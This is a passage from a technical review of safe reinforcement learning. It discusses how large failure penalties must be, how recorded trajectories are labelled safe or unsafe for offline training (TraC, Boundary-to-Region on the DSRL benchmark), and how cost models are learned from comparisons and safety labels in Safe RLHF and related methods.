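A longer planning horizon also reduces the effect of discounting, but it can lower the return of safe behaviour. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end. They derive a formula for the exact minimum penalty, using a shelf of length 1 and a speed of 0.2. If the fall takes one unit of time, the formula gives 27 for a horizon of 0.25, 4.4 for a horizon of 1 and 5.4 for a horizon of 10. The penalty rises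 between horizons of 1 and 10 because a robot with a longer horizon gives more weight to the slow, unrewarded trip to the safe end.

Their second example, a simplified satellite, shows the effect of the task reward. The satellite has to settle at a distance of 10 without coming closer than 1 or going beyond 15. They computed its value functions on a grid for γ = 0.6 and three rewards:

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
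|---|---|
| 1 at the target, at rest, and 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward function also rewards a satellite passing the target too fast to be saved. The third makes some safe states unattractive and leaves only a narrow range of thresholds, between −4.54 and −4.53, that recover the safe set. A threshold of 0 gives a smaller region, which the satellite may be unable to stay in, so subtracting that threshold may not produce a barrier function.

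Many smooth models in continuous time violate the assumption of a longest time to failure, because a state just outside the safe set can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues argue that real machines often fail sooner than these models predict, so the assumption can still be reasonable in practice.

The result also fails if the engineer tolerates some risk, because a penalty alone can't enforce the budget of a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose an agent can take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and its risk limit allows it to do so 10 percent of the time. With a small penalty, the best policy always takes the action, and with a large one it never does. At the one penalty where both choices are worth the same, every probability of taking the action is equally good, so nothing makes the agent choose 10 percent.

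### The Minmax penalty

When motion is random, even the safest policy may sometimes fail. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of failure, whatever the task rewards. They call this the Minmax penalty. They assume that episodes end in a goal state and that some goal states are unsafe.

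Their bounds depend on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is roughly the longest expected time to the end of an episode. The controllability, written κ here, is the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of failure. A policy that isn't as safe as possible fails more often by at least κ, so it loses at least κP in expectation. If r_min is at most 0 and r_max at least 0, it can gain at most (r_max − r_min)D in task reward. The safest policy is therefore better if

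P > (r_max − r_min) · D/κ.

In a deterministic environment, κ is 1 and the right-hand side is B − A, the widest possible range of task totals. Making the best policy safe for every task reward can therefore require as large a penalty as separating all trajectories. The penalty may need to be much larger when transitions are random. If task totals differ by at most 10 and the choice is between a policy that fails 1 percent of the time and one that fails 2 percent of the time, the bound is 1,000.

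Nangue Tasse and colleagues presented the bound as exact in 2023. By 2024 they had replaced it with a lower and an upper bound and proved that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard. In practice, their agent estimates a penalty from its value function during training. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which the agent penalizes unsafe transitions by the difference between the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far. This works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

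The difference between the highest and lowest value estimates is a rough estimate of the return at stake, which is what matters when setting the penalty. However, the penalty also lowers the values of states near a failure. If a penalty of P brings the lowest estimate down to −P while the highest is positive, the difference, and therefore the next penalty, will be larger than P. The penalty may grow well beyond what is necessary before the agent learns to avoid those states.

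In the first ROSARL experiments, an agent crossed a grid next to lava. A relatively small penalty was enough for it to avoid the lava consistently when its moves always succeeded. When its moves sometimes slipped, the algorithm learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often, because it started beside the lava.

A second test used a point robot from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation tasks, and ended the episode at the first collision with a hazard. The baselines were plain TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO, the last two with a cost limit of 0. All three earned similar, high returns but collided relatively often. TRPO with the learned penalty had far fewer collisions and a lower return. Returns included a reward for moving towards the goal, which the robot could collect even in an episode that ended in a collision.

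The method struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards when entering a hazard did not end the episode. In the original version of this task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent received the penalty at each step it spent in a hazard. It still explored more safely than the baselines, whose cost limit was now 25. The theory does not cover episodes that continue after the agent enters a hazard. The difficulty may also be partly because repeated penalties can push the lowest estimated value far down, which makes the next penalty larger.

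### When the largest penalty is not the best one

Minimising the probability of failure is the right aim when failure means a collision with a person, but an engineer may accept some risk to a cheap robot. In *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021) show that even when a separate constraint limits the probability of failure, the reward for ending in an unsafe state can change which policy is best.

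In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid at a cost of 1 per step, and some squares may end the episode in failure. The constraint allows a failure probability of up to 90 percent, so all three paths below satisfy it. The failure probabilities can be calculated from the returns in the paper.

| Path | Failure probability | Return, unsafe reward 0 | Return, unsafe reward −10 | Return, unsafe reward −100 |
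|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 87.5% | −3 | −11.75 | −90.5 |
| Middle | 10% | −3.8 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Safest | 0% | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Van Havermaet and colleagues want the agent to take the middle path. An unsafe reward of 0 makes the riskiest path best, because failing early avoids the cost of further steps, while a reward of −100 makes the long detour best. They describe −10 as carefully selected, but any penalty between about 1.03 and 42 would work. Finding this range requires knowing the returns and risks of the paths in advance. An engineer who wants the lowest possible risk would need a penalty above 42.

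Their algorithm, masked constrained policy optimisation (MCPO), removes the unsafe reward from the objective, so that only the constraint enforces safety. It leaves out the step into the unsafe state when it estimates how good an action was. It also trains its reward predictions only on the part of each run before a failure, so that it doesn't count the missing rewards as zeros. Setting the unsafe reward to 0 would not remove it from the objective, as the first column of returns shows.

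Experiments compared MCPO with CPO on continuous versions of the navigation task, using 10 random seeds. In the first version, the unsafe areas were lakes and the constraint allowed failure in up to 80 percent of runs. CPO mostly avoided the lakes with an unsafe reward of −500 and avoided them entirely with −5,000. MCPO performed equally well with either value and took a shorter path than CPO, and its higher risk stayed within the limit. In the second version, the unsafe area was a coast, the unsafe reward was 0 and the limit was 90 percent. CPO steered toward failure, while MCPO had a lower risk and again found a shorter path. In a foraging task with an unsafe reward of −500, MCPO also chose more valuable and riskier patches than CPO.

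The main measure in these comparisons was the return of completed runs, which leaves out runs that ended in failure. That measure suits tasks with replaceable robots, the use Van Havermaet and colleagues recommend for the method. Where failures are serious, CPO's more cautious paths may well be preferable.

### The cost of a large penalty

In theory, a zero-risk task allows any penalty above the minimum, but Massiani and colleagues warn that a huge one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. An agent that meets a huge penalty early may stop trying actions that it needs for the task. A neural network must also represent both the penalty and the small differences in task reward. With a penalty of 15,000, an error of 1 percent is 150, while task returns range only from 0 to 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ =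 0.99.

Rare penalties also make returns noisy. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and each failure incurs an undiscounted penalty of 15,000. The average penalty is 15 per run, but its standard deviation is about 474. Estimating the average with a standard error of 1 would take roughly 225,000 runs.

Training can fail at much smaller penalties. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested penalties for constraint violations in ordinary training, then evaluated the trained agents with a safety filter. The return was highest with a penalty weight of 0.1, and training did not converge with weights above 1. These numbers do not carry over to other tasks, because what counts as a large penalty depends on the scale of the reward.

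### Keeping reward and cost apart

These difficulties are a reason to keep separate totals for reward and cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) computes an update direction for each, then combines them so that every update achieves a fixed fraction of the possible cost reduction and uses any remaining room to improve the reward. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) defines a value function for reaching a reward threshold while always satisfying a penalty threshold. Neither approach requires choosing a penalty large enough to outweigh the task reward.

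For training, some evidence favours penalties over separate constraints. Massiani and colleagues cite a Safety Gym benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed algorithms such as CPO. Their theorem may explain this when the tolerance for failure is zero, because a large enough penalty then gives the same optimal policies as the constraint.

The case for two totals is much stronger for labelling. If the recording marks the unsafe steps, one can count them directly, without a penalty. If it contains only the combined return, one can't apply a larger penalty afterwards, because the number of unsafe steps is unknown. In the cart-pole example, the return of 250 doesn't show which run spent 50 steps in an unsafe position.

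A separate cost function still requires someone to define what counts as harm. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that writing this definition can take a prohibitive amount of work. For a self-driving car, the cost function would have to cover every unsafe manoeuvre, including aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, and account for all surrounding road users.

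## Sorting recorded trajectories into good and bad examples

If a recording includes the cost of every step, an engineer can label each trajectory by its episodic cost and use the labels to train a new policy. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed set of recordings, which suits tasks where trial runs are dangerous or expensive. But the agent can't try an action to see what happens, so what it learns about situations outside the recordings is unreliable.

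### The DSRL benchmark

The usual test data come from the DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) benchmark. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. Recent work such as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still uses them.

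| Suite | Tasks | Main sources of cost | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | entering a hazard, exceeding a speed limit | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | leaving a safe region, exceeding a speed limit | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | collisions, leaving the road, speeding | 10, 20, 40 |

Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms with many budgets to get a wide mix of cautious and reckless behaviour. They then removed trajectories whose return and cost were close to those of many others. The share of unsafe trajectories in a dataset depends on this selection, so it doesn't estimate the violation probability of any policy.

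To score a trained policy, the benchmark divides the policy's average cost per episode by the budget. A policy counts as safe if this normalised cost is at most 1, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget. The normalised reward is 0 at the lowest return recorded for the task and 1 at the highest. Published scores are averages over 180 episodes: three budgets, three training runs per budget and 20 test episodes per run.

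The simplest way to use the labels is to delete the unsafe trajectories and imitate the rest. The benchmark includes this method as BC-Safe, along with BC-All, which imitates all the trajectories.

### Two sorting steps in TraC

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) also uses the unsafe trajectories, as examples of what to avoid. Its method, TraC, uses the budget to separate safe trajectories from unsafe ones, then ranks the safe ones by return. The top x percent of the safe trajectories form the "desirable" set. The bottom y percent and all the unsafe trajectories form the "undesirable" set. TraC leaves out any safe trajectories in between.

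The table below applies this to six invented trajectories with x = y = 50. Every trajectory marked "unsafe" is also undesirable.

| Trajectory | Return | Cost | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | safe, undesirable | safe, undesirable | safe, undesirable |
| B | 45 | 8 | safe, desirable | safe, undesirable | safe, undesirable |
| C | 60 | 14 | unsafe | safe, desirable | safe, desirable |
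| D | 50 | 18 | unsafe | safe, desirable | safe, undesirable |
| E | 80 | 30 | unsafe | unsafe | safe, desirable |
| F | 95 | 38 | unsafe | unsafe | safe, desirable |

Raising the budget can make an unsafe trajectory safe but never a safe one unsafe, whereas it can change the desirable label in either direction. Trajectory D is a bad example at a budget of 10 and a good one at 20. At 40 it is a bad example again, because E and F become safe and D falls into the lower half. Trajectory A does no harm but is a bad example at every budget.

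The budget also determines how many examples of each kind there are:

| Set | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Desirable (x = 50) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Undesirable (y = 50) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Undesirable (y = 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

At a budget of 10, there is only one good example, and at 40, with y = 0, there are no bad ones. Both extremes occur in the benchmark. The highest cost in the data for CarRun, a task from the Bullet suite, is 40, so every trajectory is safe at a budget of 40. In CarCircle2, from Safety-Gymnasium, costs go up to 400 and the lowest budget is 20. In the journal version of *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note that low budgets make training hard because the data then contain few safe trajectories and many tempting but risky ones.

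### The policy as a classifier

TraC first trains a reference policy, π_ref, to imitate the whole dataset. It then trains the final policy π, which starts as a copy of the reference, using a score for each trajectory:

ψ = α · Σ γᵗ · ln[π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)],

where α is a positive constant. The score is positive if the recorded actions are, on the whole, more probable under π than under the reference. An S-shaped function turns it into a number between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−ψ)), which TraC treats as the probability that the trajectory is desirable. Training minimises the usual loss for a two-class classifier, which is the average of

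- −λ_d · w · ln p for each desirable trajectory, and
- −λ_u · w · ln(1 − p) for each undesirable one.

At first, π equals π_ref, so p is 0.5 for every trajectory. If training makes each action in a 100-step trajectory 5 percent more probable, p rises to 0.65 with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the values Gong and colleagues use for the Bullet tasks. The classifier has no network of its own, so training can improve its predictions only by changing the policy.

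With the S-shaped function, the loss hardly changes once p is close to 0, so training largely stops pushing the bad actions down. A simpler objective that raised the log-probability of good actions and lowered that of bad ones could keep pushing the bad actions down indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower limit.

The factor w is the weight of a single trajectory. Let v be its return, scaled so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. With δ = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, the weights are:

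- δ + (1 − δ)v for a desirable trajectory,
- δ + (1 − δ)(1 − v) for a safe but undesirable one,
- 1 for an unsafe one.

Trajectory A has the lowest return, so its weight is 1, the same as for an unsafe trajectory. The weights also don't depend on how far a trajectory exceeds the budget. At a budget of 10, C and F have the same weight, although F has nearly three times the cost.

The constants λ_d and λ_u balance the desirable and undesirable sets. Gong and colleagues choose them so that, before individual weights are applied, the desirable set has η times the total weight of the undesirable set. In the main experiments, η is between 0.25 and 0.5. On the MetaDrive task mediummean, raising η from 0.25 to 2 lowered the reward from 0.74 to 0.66. Under their formula, a larger η gives the desirable set more weight, although they say it gives that set less.

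For long tasks, TraC trains on segments, which are three quarters of a trajectory in Safety-Gymnasium and one quarter in MetaDrive. Each segment apparently keeps the label of its trajectory. A collision in one quarter of a drive can therefore make another quarter a bad example, even if nothing went wrong in it.

### Safe trajectories as bad examples

When y is above 0, "undesirable" no longer means unsafe. The classifier learns to separate trajectories worth imitating from all others, and training makes the policy less likely to repeat A, the least harmful of the six trajectories. This may be reasonable for a robot that would otherwise learn to stand still, but it means p can't serve as a safety score.

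Gong and colleagues set the fractions to x = 50 and y = 0 for Bullet, x = 25 and y = 0 for MetaDrive, and x = y = 50 for Safety-Gymnasium. The mixing of safe and unsafe trajectories therefore affects only Safety-Gymnasium, but that suite has 21 of the 38 tasks.

They varied the fractions on two tasks. On AntCircle, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, changing y had little effect on the reward, but the cost was lowest at y = 0, and a larger x also reduced it. On mediummean, raising either fraction lowered both reward and cost. So taking bad examples from the safe trajectories increased the cost on AntCircle and reduced it on mediummean. Neither task belongs to Safety-Gymnasium, the suite that uses y = 50, so these tests don't show whether that value was a good choice there.

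Another test compared training on one set with training on both, across three tasks. Training on only undesirable trajectories produced a policy that earned very little reward and sometimes had a very high cost, presumably because most of the many ways to differ from a bad example are also bad. Training on only desirable trajectories gave high reward and fairly low cost, but using both sets worked best.

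Pretraining the reference policy is crucial. Without it, the average reward on the Bullet tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Replacing the reference policy with a uniform distribution over actions had a much smaller effect. The average reward stayed at 0.61, and the average cost rose to 0.99, almost entirely because the cost on AntCircle rose from 0.98 to 4.73.

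### Boundary-to-Region

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different kind of imitation, the decision transformer. This is a neural network that predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from a target, such as the return still to be earned. The constrained version, CDT, adds a second target, the cost still to come. In training, both targets come from the rest of the recorded trajectory. In operation, the engineer sets the initial cost target to the budget.

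This treats the budget as a value to hit, although any cost below it is acceptable. In the example with six trajectories and a budget of 20, the network is meant to imitate trajectories whose cost is close to 20. Only D qualifies, yet C has a higher return and a lower cost. Examples near the budget are often scarce in real datasets, and a small error near the budget is enough to exceed it.

A lower target doesn't reliably solve the problem. Su and colleagues gave CDT targets of 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the budget on four tasks. On mediummean, CDT's normalised cost was between 1.85 and 1.97 at all four targets. On harddense, a harder driving task, CDT stayed within the budget, but its reward was at most 0.25, compared with 0.48 for their own method.

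Boundary-to-Region (B2R) discards the unsafe trajectories and changes the cost targets of the rest. It raises a trajectory's cost target at every step by the budget minus the trajectory's total cost. At a budget of 20, the targets for trajectory C run from 20 to 6 instead of from 14 to 0. States, actions and rewards stay the same. All safe trajectories now start from the same target, so the network learns from A, B, C and D at that budget.

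The new target is the remaining budget described in the section on budget tracking. The original target at step t is C minus the cost so far, so adding d − C gives d minus the cost so far. Like Sauté RL, B2R therefore trains a policy that depends on the remaining budget, but it trains by imitation and doesn't penalize the policy for exceeding the budget.

Su and colleagues also tried spreading the added amount evenly over the steps, assigning it to random steps, and multiplying all targets by d/C, which is undefined for a trajectory like A that has no cost. Adding a constant gave the best balance of reward and cost on nine tasks. Leaving the targets unchanged raised the cost on nearly all of them, often above the budget, with about the same reward. Keeping the unsafe trajectories also raised the cost and made the results less stable.

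B2R depends on having enough safe trajectories. The next table gives its normalised cost for a budget of 10 when it is trained on part of the safe data.

| Task | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 2.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DroneCircle | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| easysparse | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| mediummean | 0.33 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Su and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which fits the first two tasks down to 20 percent of the data. On mediummean, the policy stayed within budget with 5 percent but had more than twice the allowed cost with 20 percent, so with so few examples the outcome may depend mostly on which ones were sampled. The values for BallCircle and DroneCircle in the last column are doubtful because they equal the averages over three budgets in the main results, and another table in the paper gives 0.81 for BallCircle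 at a budget of 10.

Under stricter budgets, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites, B2R stayed within budget on all six tasks tested and earned more reward than FISOR. It was close to the limit on two of them, with normalised costs of 0.98 and 0.99.

### Results on the benchmark

The table counts the tasks with a normalised cost below 1 and gives the average reward and cost for each suite.

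| Method | Tasks within budget | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 of 38 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 31 of 38 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 of 38 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| TraC | 34 of 38 | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| B2R | 35 of 38 | 0.42, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.62 |

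Most of the gain in safety comes from the labels. Deleting the unsafe trajectories raises the number of tasks within budget from 7 to 31, and the two newer methods add only three or four more. They improve on BC-Safe mainly by earning a higher reward, especially in MetaDrive. On CarCircle2, where the budgets are tiny compared with the recorded costs, all five methods exceed the budget.

Safety-Gymnasium is the only suite where TraC has a higher average cost than BC-Safe, and the only one where TraC uses safe trajectories as bad examples. This is weak evidence that the practice is harmful, because without two speed-limit tasks, TraC's average would be slightly lower than BC-Safe's.

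B2R leads TraC in MetaDrive by less than Su and colleagues report. They give TraC a reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05, while the table uses Gong and colleagues' figures, a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.55.

Averaging over budgets can also hide a failure. On easysparse, B2R's normalised cost was 0.26 at a budget of 10, 1.08 at 20 and 0.81 at 40. The average is well below 1, so the task counts as solved, although the policy trained for a budget of 20 exceeded that budget.

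The baseline scores may also be better than an engineer could achieve with recordings alone. Liu and colleagues tuned their algorithms' settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which is impossible if trial runs are too dangerous.

### No guarantee for the trained policy

Neither method guarantees that the trained policy's expected cost is within the budget, let alone that its violation probability is small. A trajectory may be labelled safe because of luck. Suppose the budget is 10 and an action has a cost of 0 half the time and 30 otherwise. The trajectories in which its cost was 0 are labelled safe, but a policy that imitates them perfectly takes the same action, so it exceeds the budget half the time and has an average cost of 15. Liu and colleagues point out that their data contain similar lucky trajectories. In some navigation tasks, the random starting position sometimes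 leaves a clear path to the goal, so the agent earns a high reward with zero cost.

They also tested the effect of false labels by relabelling up to 10 percent of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. Several algorithms then earned much less reward and caused more harm. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee for the selected dataset, but even a dataset with no false labels would contain the lucky trajectories.

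The policy can also reach situations that no training example covers. B2R discards every trajectory that exceeds the budget, so the remaining budget is never negative in training. If the trained policy exceeds the budget, the remaining budget in its input becomes negative, and nothing in its training determines whether it will slow down or carry on.

Su and colleagues state a theorem that B2R stays within its budget d with high probability. It assumes that the policy implicitly predicts its own costs, that these predictions add up to at most d − m/2 for some margin m, and that they are wrong by at most σ per step on average. It also assumes that σH is less than m, where H is the number of steps. But the proof allows the errors to add up to m, so it only shows that the total cost is at most d + m/2, which exceeds the budget. The assumptions do imply an expected cost of at most d − m/2 + σH,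 which is within the budget if σH is at most m/2. To use this result, an engineer would have to know how accurate the predictions are in the states that the trained policy will visit, and can't learn that from the recordings alone.

Test runs can put an upper bound on the violation probability, but the benchmark has few of them. Each method gets 60 test episodes per task and budget, 20 for each of three trained policies. Even if none of the 60 exceeded the budget, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the policies' average violation probability would be almost 5 percent.

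## Learning from labels when the scale and threshold are unknown

All the methods so far rely on a number someone has already chosen, such as a budget or a threshold on return. When people judge behaviour by comparing trajectories, or by accepting or rejecting them, there may be no such number and no cost function. Even a known threshold only makes sense with the reward scale it belongs to.

### Rescaling and shifting the reward

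Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number, so the threshold must change in proportion. If the warehouse cart earns its reward per foot instead of per metre, returns grow by a factor of 3.28 and the threshold of 6 becomes 19.7. If the engineer keeps the threshold at 6, the five-step crawl is labelled safe because its return rises from 3 to 9.8.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the undiscounted return by cT, where T is the number of steps. If all trajectories have the same length, raising the threshold by cT preserves their labels, but if their lengths differ, there may be no threshold that does. The next table adds 1 per step to the returns of the late sprint, the crawl, and a longer crawl in which the cart waits ten more steps at the end.

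| Trajectory | Steps | Original return | Label at θ = 6 | New return | Label at θ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late sprint | 5 | 10 | safe | 15 | safe |
| Crawl | 5 | 3 | unsafe | 8 | unsafe |
| Long crawl | 15 | 3 | unsafe | 18 | safe |

The new threshold of 11 labels the five-step trajectories correctly, but the long crawl changes from unsafe to safe. No other threshold would fix this, because the long crawl now has a higher return than the sprint. The sprint originally led by 7 but has ten fewer steps, so adding any constant above 0.7 to each step's reward reverses the order. Discounting reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.9, the order reverses for constants above about 1.34.

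### Comparisons give an order but no threshold

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to score either one. The usual way to learn a reward function from such comparisons assumes that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(G_A − G_B))),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Only the difference between the returns matters. If both segments have the same number of steps, a constant added to every step cancels out, so no number of such comparisons can reveal it. A learned reward function may therefore order equal-length trajectories perfectly and still give the wrong labels when someone applies a threshold to trajectories of other lengths.

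*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories fix the returns only up to a common constant. In the paper's setting, complete trajectories never end and rewards are discounted by a factor γ. Let Φ be any function of the state that has the same value k in every initial state. Changing the reward for each transition from s to s′ from r to r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes every return by exactly −k, because the other terms cancel along the trajectory. All comparisons stay the same, but a threshold on return would also have to change by −k to give the same labels.

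Comparisons between fragments of any length are more informative. In theory they determine the reward of every possible transition, because a person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. This result requires unlimited data, a known β and mistakes that follow the formula exactly. The frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. For example, if a person prefers fragment A to fragment B 73 percent of the time, A's return is higher by about 1/β. If the person never made mistakes, the comparisons would show only which fragment is better, and the scale of the reward would remain unknown.

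Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's return doesn't change which policy is best, so this ambiguity is harmless for training, but it can change threshold labels. Even a fully known reward function would not determine the safety threshold if nobody had been asked which trajectories are safe. A few safety labels would at least narrow the range. For example, if a trajectory with a return of 10 is safe and one with a return of 3 is unsafe, the threshold lies between 3 and 10.

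### Fixing the zero in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combines comparisons with safety labels to train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. The prompt serves as the initial state and the response as the trajectory. A separate cost model gives each response a single harm score C.

Paid annotators first label each response harmless or harmful, and it counts as harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compare responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For each pair, let y₁ be the more harmful response and y₂ the other, and let s be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Training minimises the average of

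−ln σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first term comes from the comparison and doesn't change if every cost shifts by the same amount. The other two terms do change. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero.

Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 3 and a harmless one a cost of 1. The costs are in the right order, but both are on the harmful side of zero. Lowering both by 2 leaves the first term at 0.13 and reduces the sum of the other two from 1.36 to 0.63. The labels thus place the zero of the learned score between harmful and harmless responses, which the comparisons alone could not do.

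Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to enforce and instead require the average cost to be at most −m, where the engineer chooses m. They intend m to control how often the model gives harmful responses, but the average doesn't determine this, because very harmless responses have negative costs that can offset the harmful ones. For example, the average is −1 if half the responses have a cost of −7 and the other half are harmful, with a cost of 5. Markov's inequality doesn't bound the share of harmful responses, because it requires costs of at least 0.

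They trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds with new annotations each time. The share of responses to their test prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Ratings of helpfulness also improved, so the model did not simply learn to refuse. The cost model put 95.6 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round but about 85 percent in the next two, probably because the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

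### Later cost models

Several later methods keep this loss or use a similar one. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) restates it together with the limit on average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also trains its cost model on both comparisons and safety labels, and defines a response as safe if its cost is at most 0.

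*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) drops the label terms but still treats a cost above 0 as harmful. Comparisons alone don't determine where that boundary should be. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the unknown constant could differ between prompts. We then learn little about harm from a high-confidence guarantee that costs stay below zero, unless something else in the training fixes the zero.

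In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train the cost model on labels alone, without comparisons between responses. They argue that comparisons can outweigh the labels, because k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. A harmless response may then get a positive cost just because it is slightly worse than another harmless one. They give an example with only five responses.

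This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues print, which counts both labels again in every comparison. A response in k − 1 comparisons has its label counted k − 1 times, so the balance between labels and comparisons doesn't shift as k grows. When a harmless response has a predicted cost of 0, each label term pushes that cost down with a strength of 1/2, while a comparison with a less costly response pushes it up with a strength below 1/2. If the model could adjust each cost independently, comparisons with other harmless responses wouldn't leave any harmless response with a cost above zero. A neural network can't do this, so errors remain possible, but the number of comparisons doesn't cause them.

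The errors Pandit and colleagues give as examples may have a simpler cause. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their own model scored it 0.05. They attribute such errors to sensitivity to words like "lock picking" and "unethical", but a model trained on labels could have the same sensitivity.

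Their classifier agreed with human safety judgments about 92 percent of the time, and people preferred the resulting language model in about 60 percent of comparisons with existing methods. However, Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less effectively than their combined cost model. They argue that comparisons show which direction is an improvement, whereas labels only show which side of the boundary a response is on. The two studies used different data and models, so they don't settle which approach is better.

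A score between 0 and 1 has one clear advantage, which is that Markov's inequality applies to it. If the average score is at most 0.05, at most 10 percent of responses can score above 0.5. This bound applies only to the classifier's scores, and the classifier may be wrong.

### Inferring state costs from verdicts

Training a robot works better with a cost at each step than with a single score per trajectory. RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), the method of Chirra and colleagues, infers these costs from safe or unsafe labels. A person or a program divides each trajectory into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A segment can be a single step or the whole trajectory.

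RLSF assumes that every step costs either 0 or 1. This fixes the scale, so a budget is simply a number of unsafe steps, but the engineer still has to supply the budget. If p(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of these values. Over a long segment the product gets so close to zero that training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate is

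p(s, a) = n_safe/(n_safe + n_unsafe),

where the two numbers count how often the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. A pair gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments.

If the verdicts are correct, an unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1. A harmless pair can also get a cost of 1 because it appears in unsafe segments. For example, every trajectory of the warehouse cart begins at (12, 0). Suppose each verdict covers a whole trajectory, the first action is always to speed up, and most early trajectories are unsafe. That first step then gets a cost of 1, and with a budget of 0, every policy that starts moving immediately seems unsafe. However, a policy that stays within budget under these inflated costs also stays within the true budget, provided the feedback covers every state-action pair.

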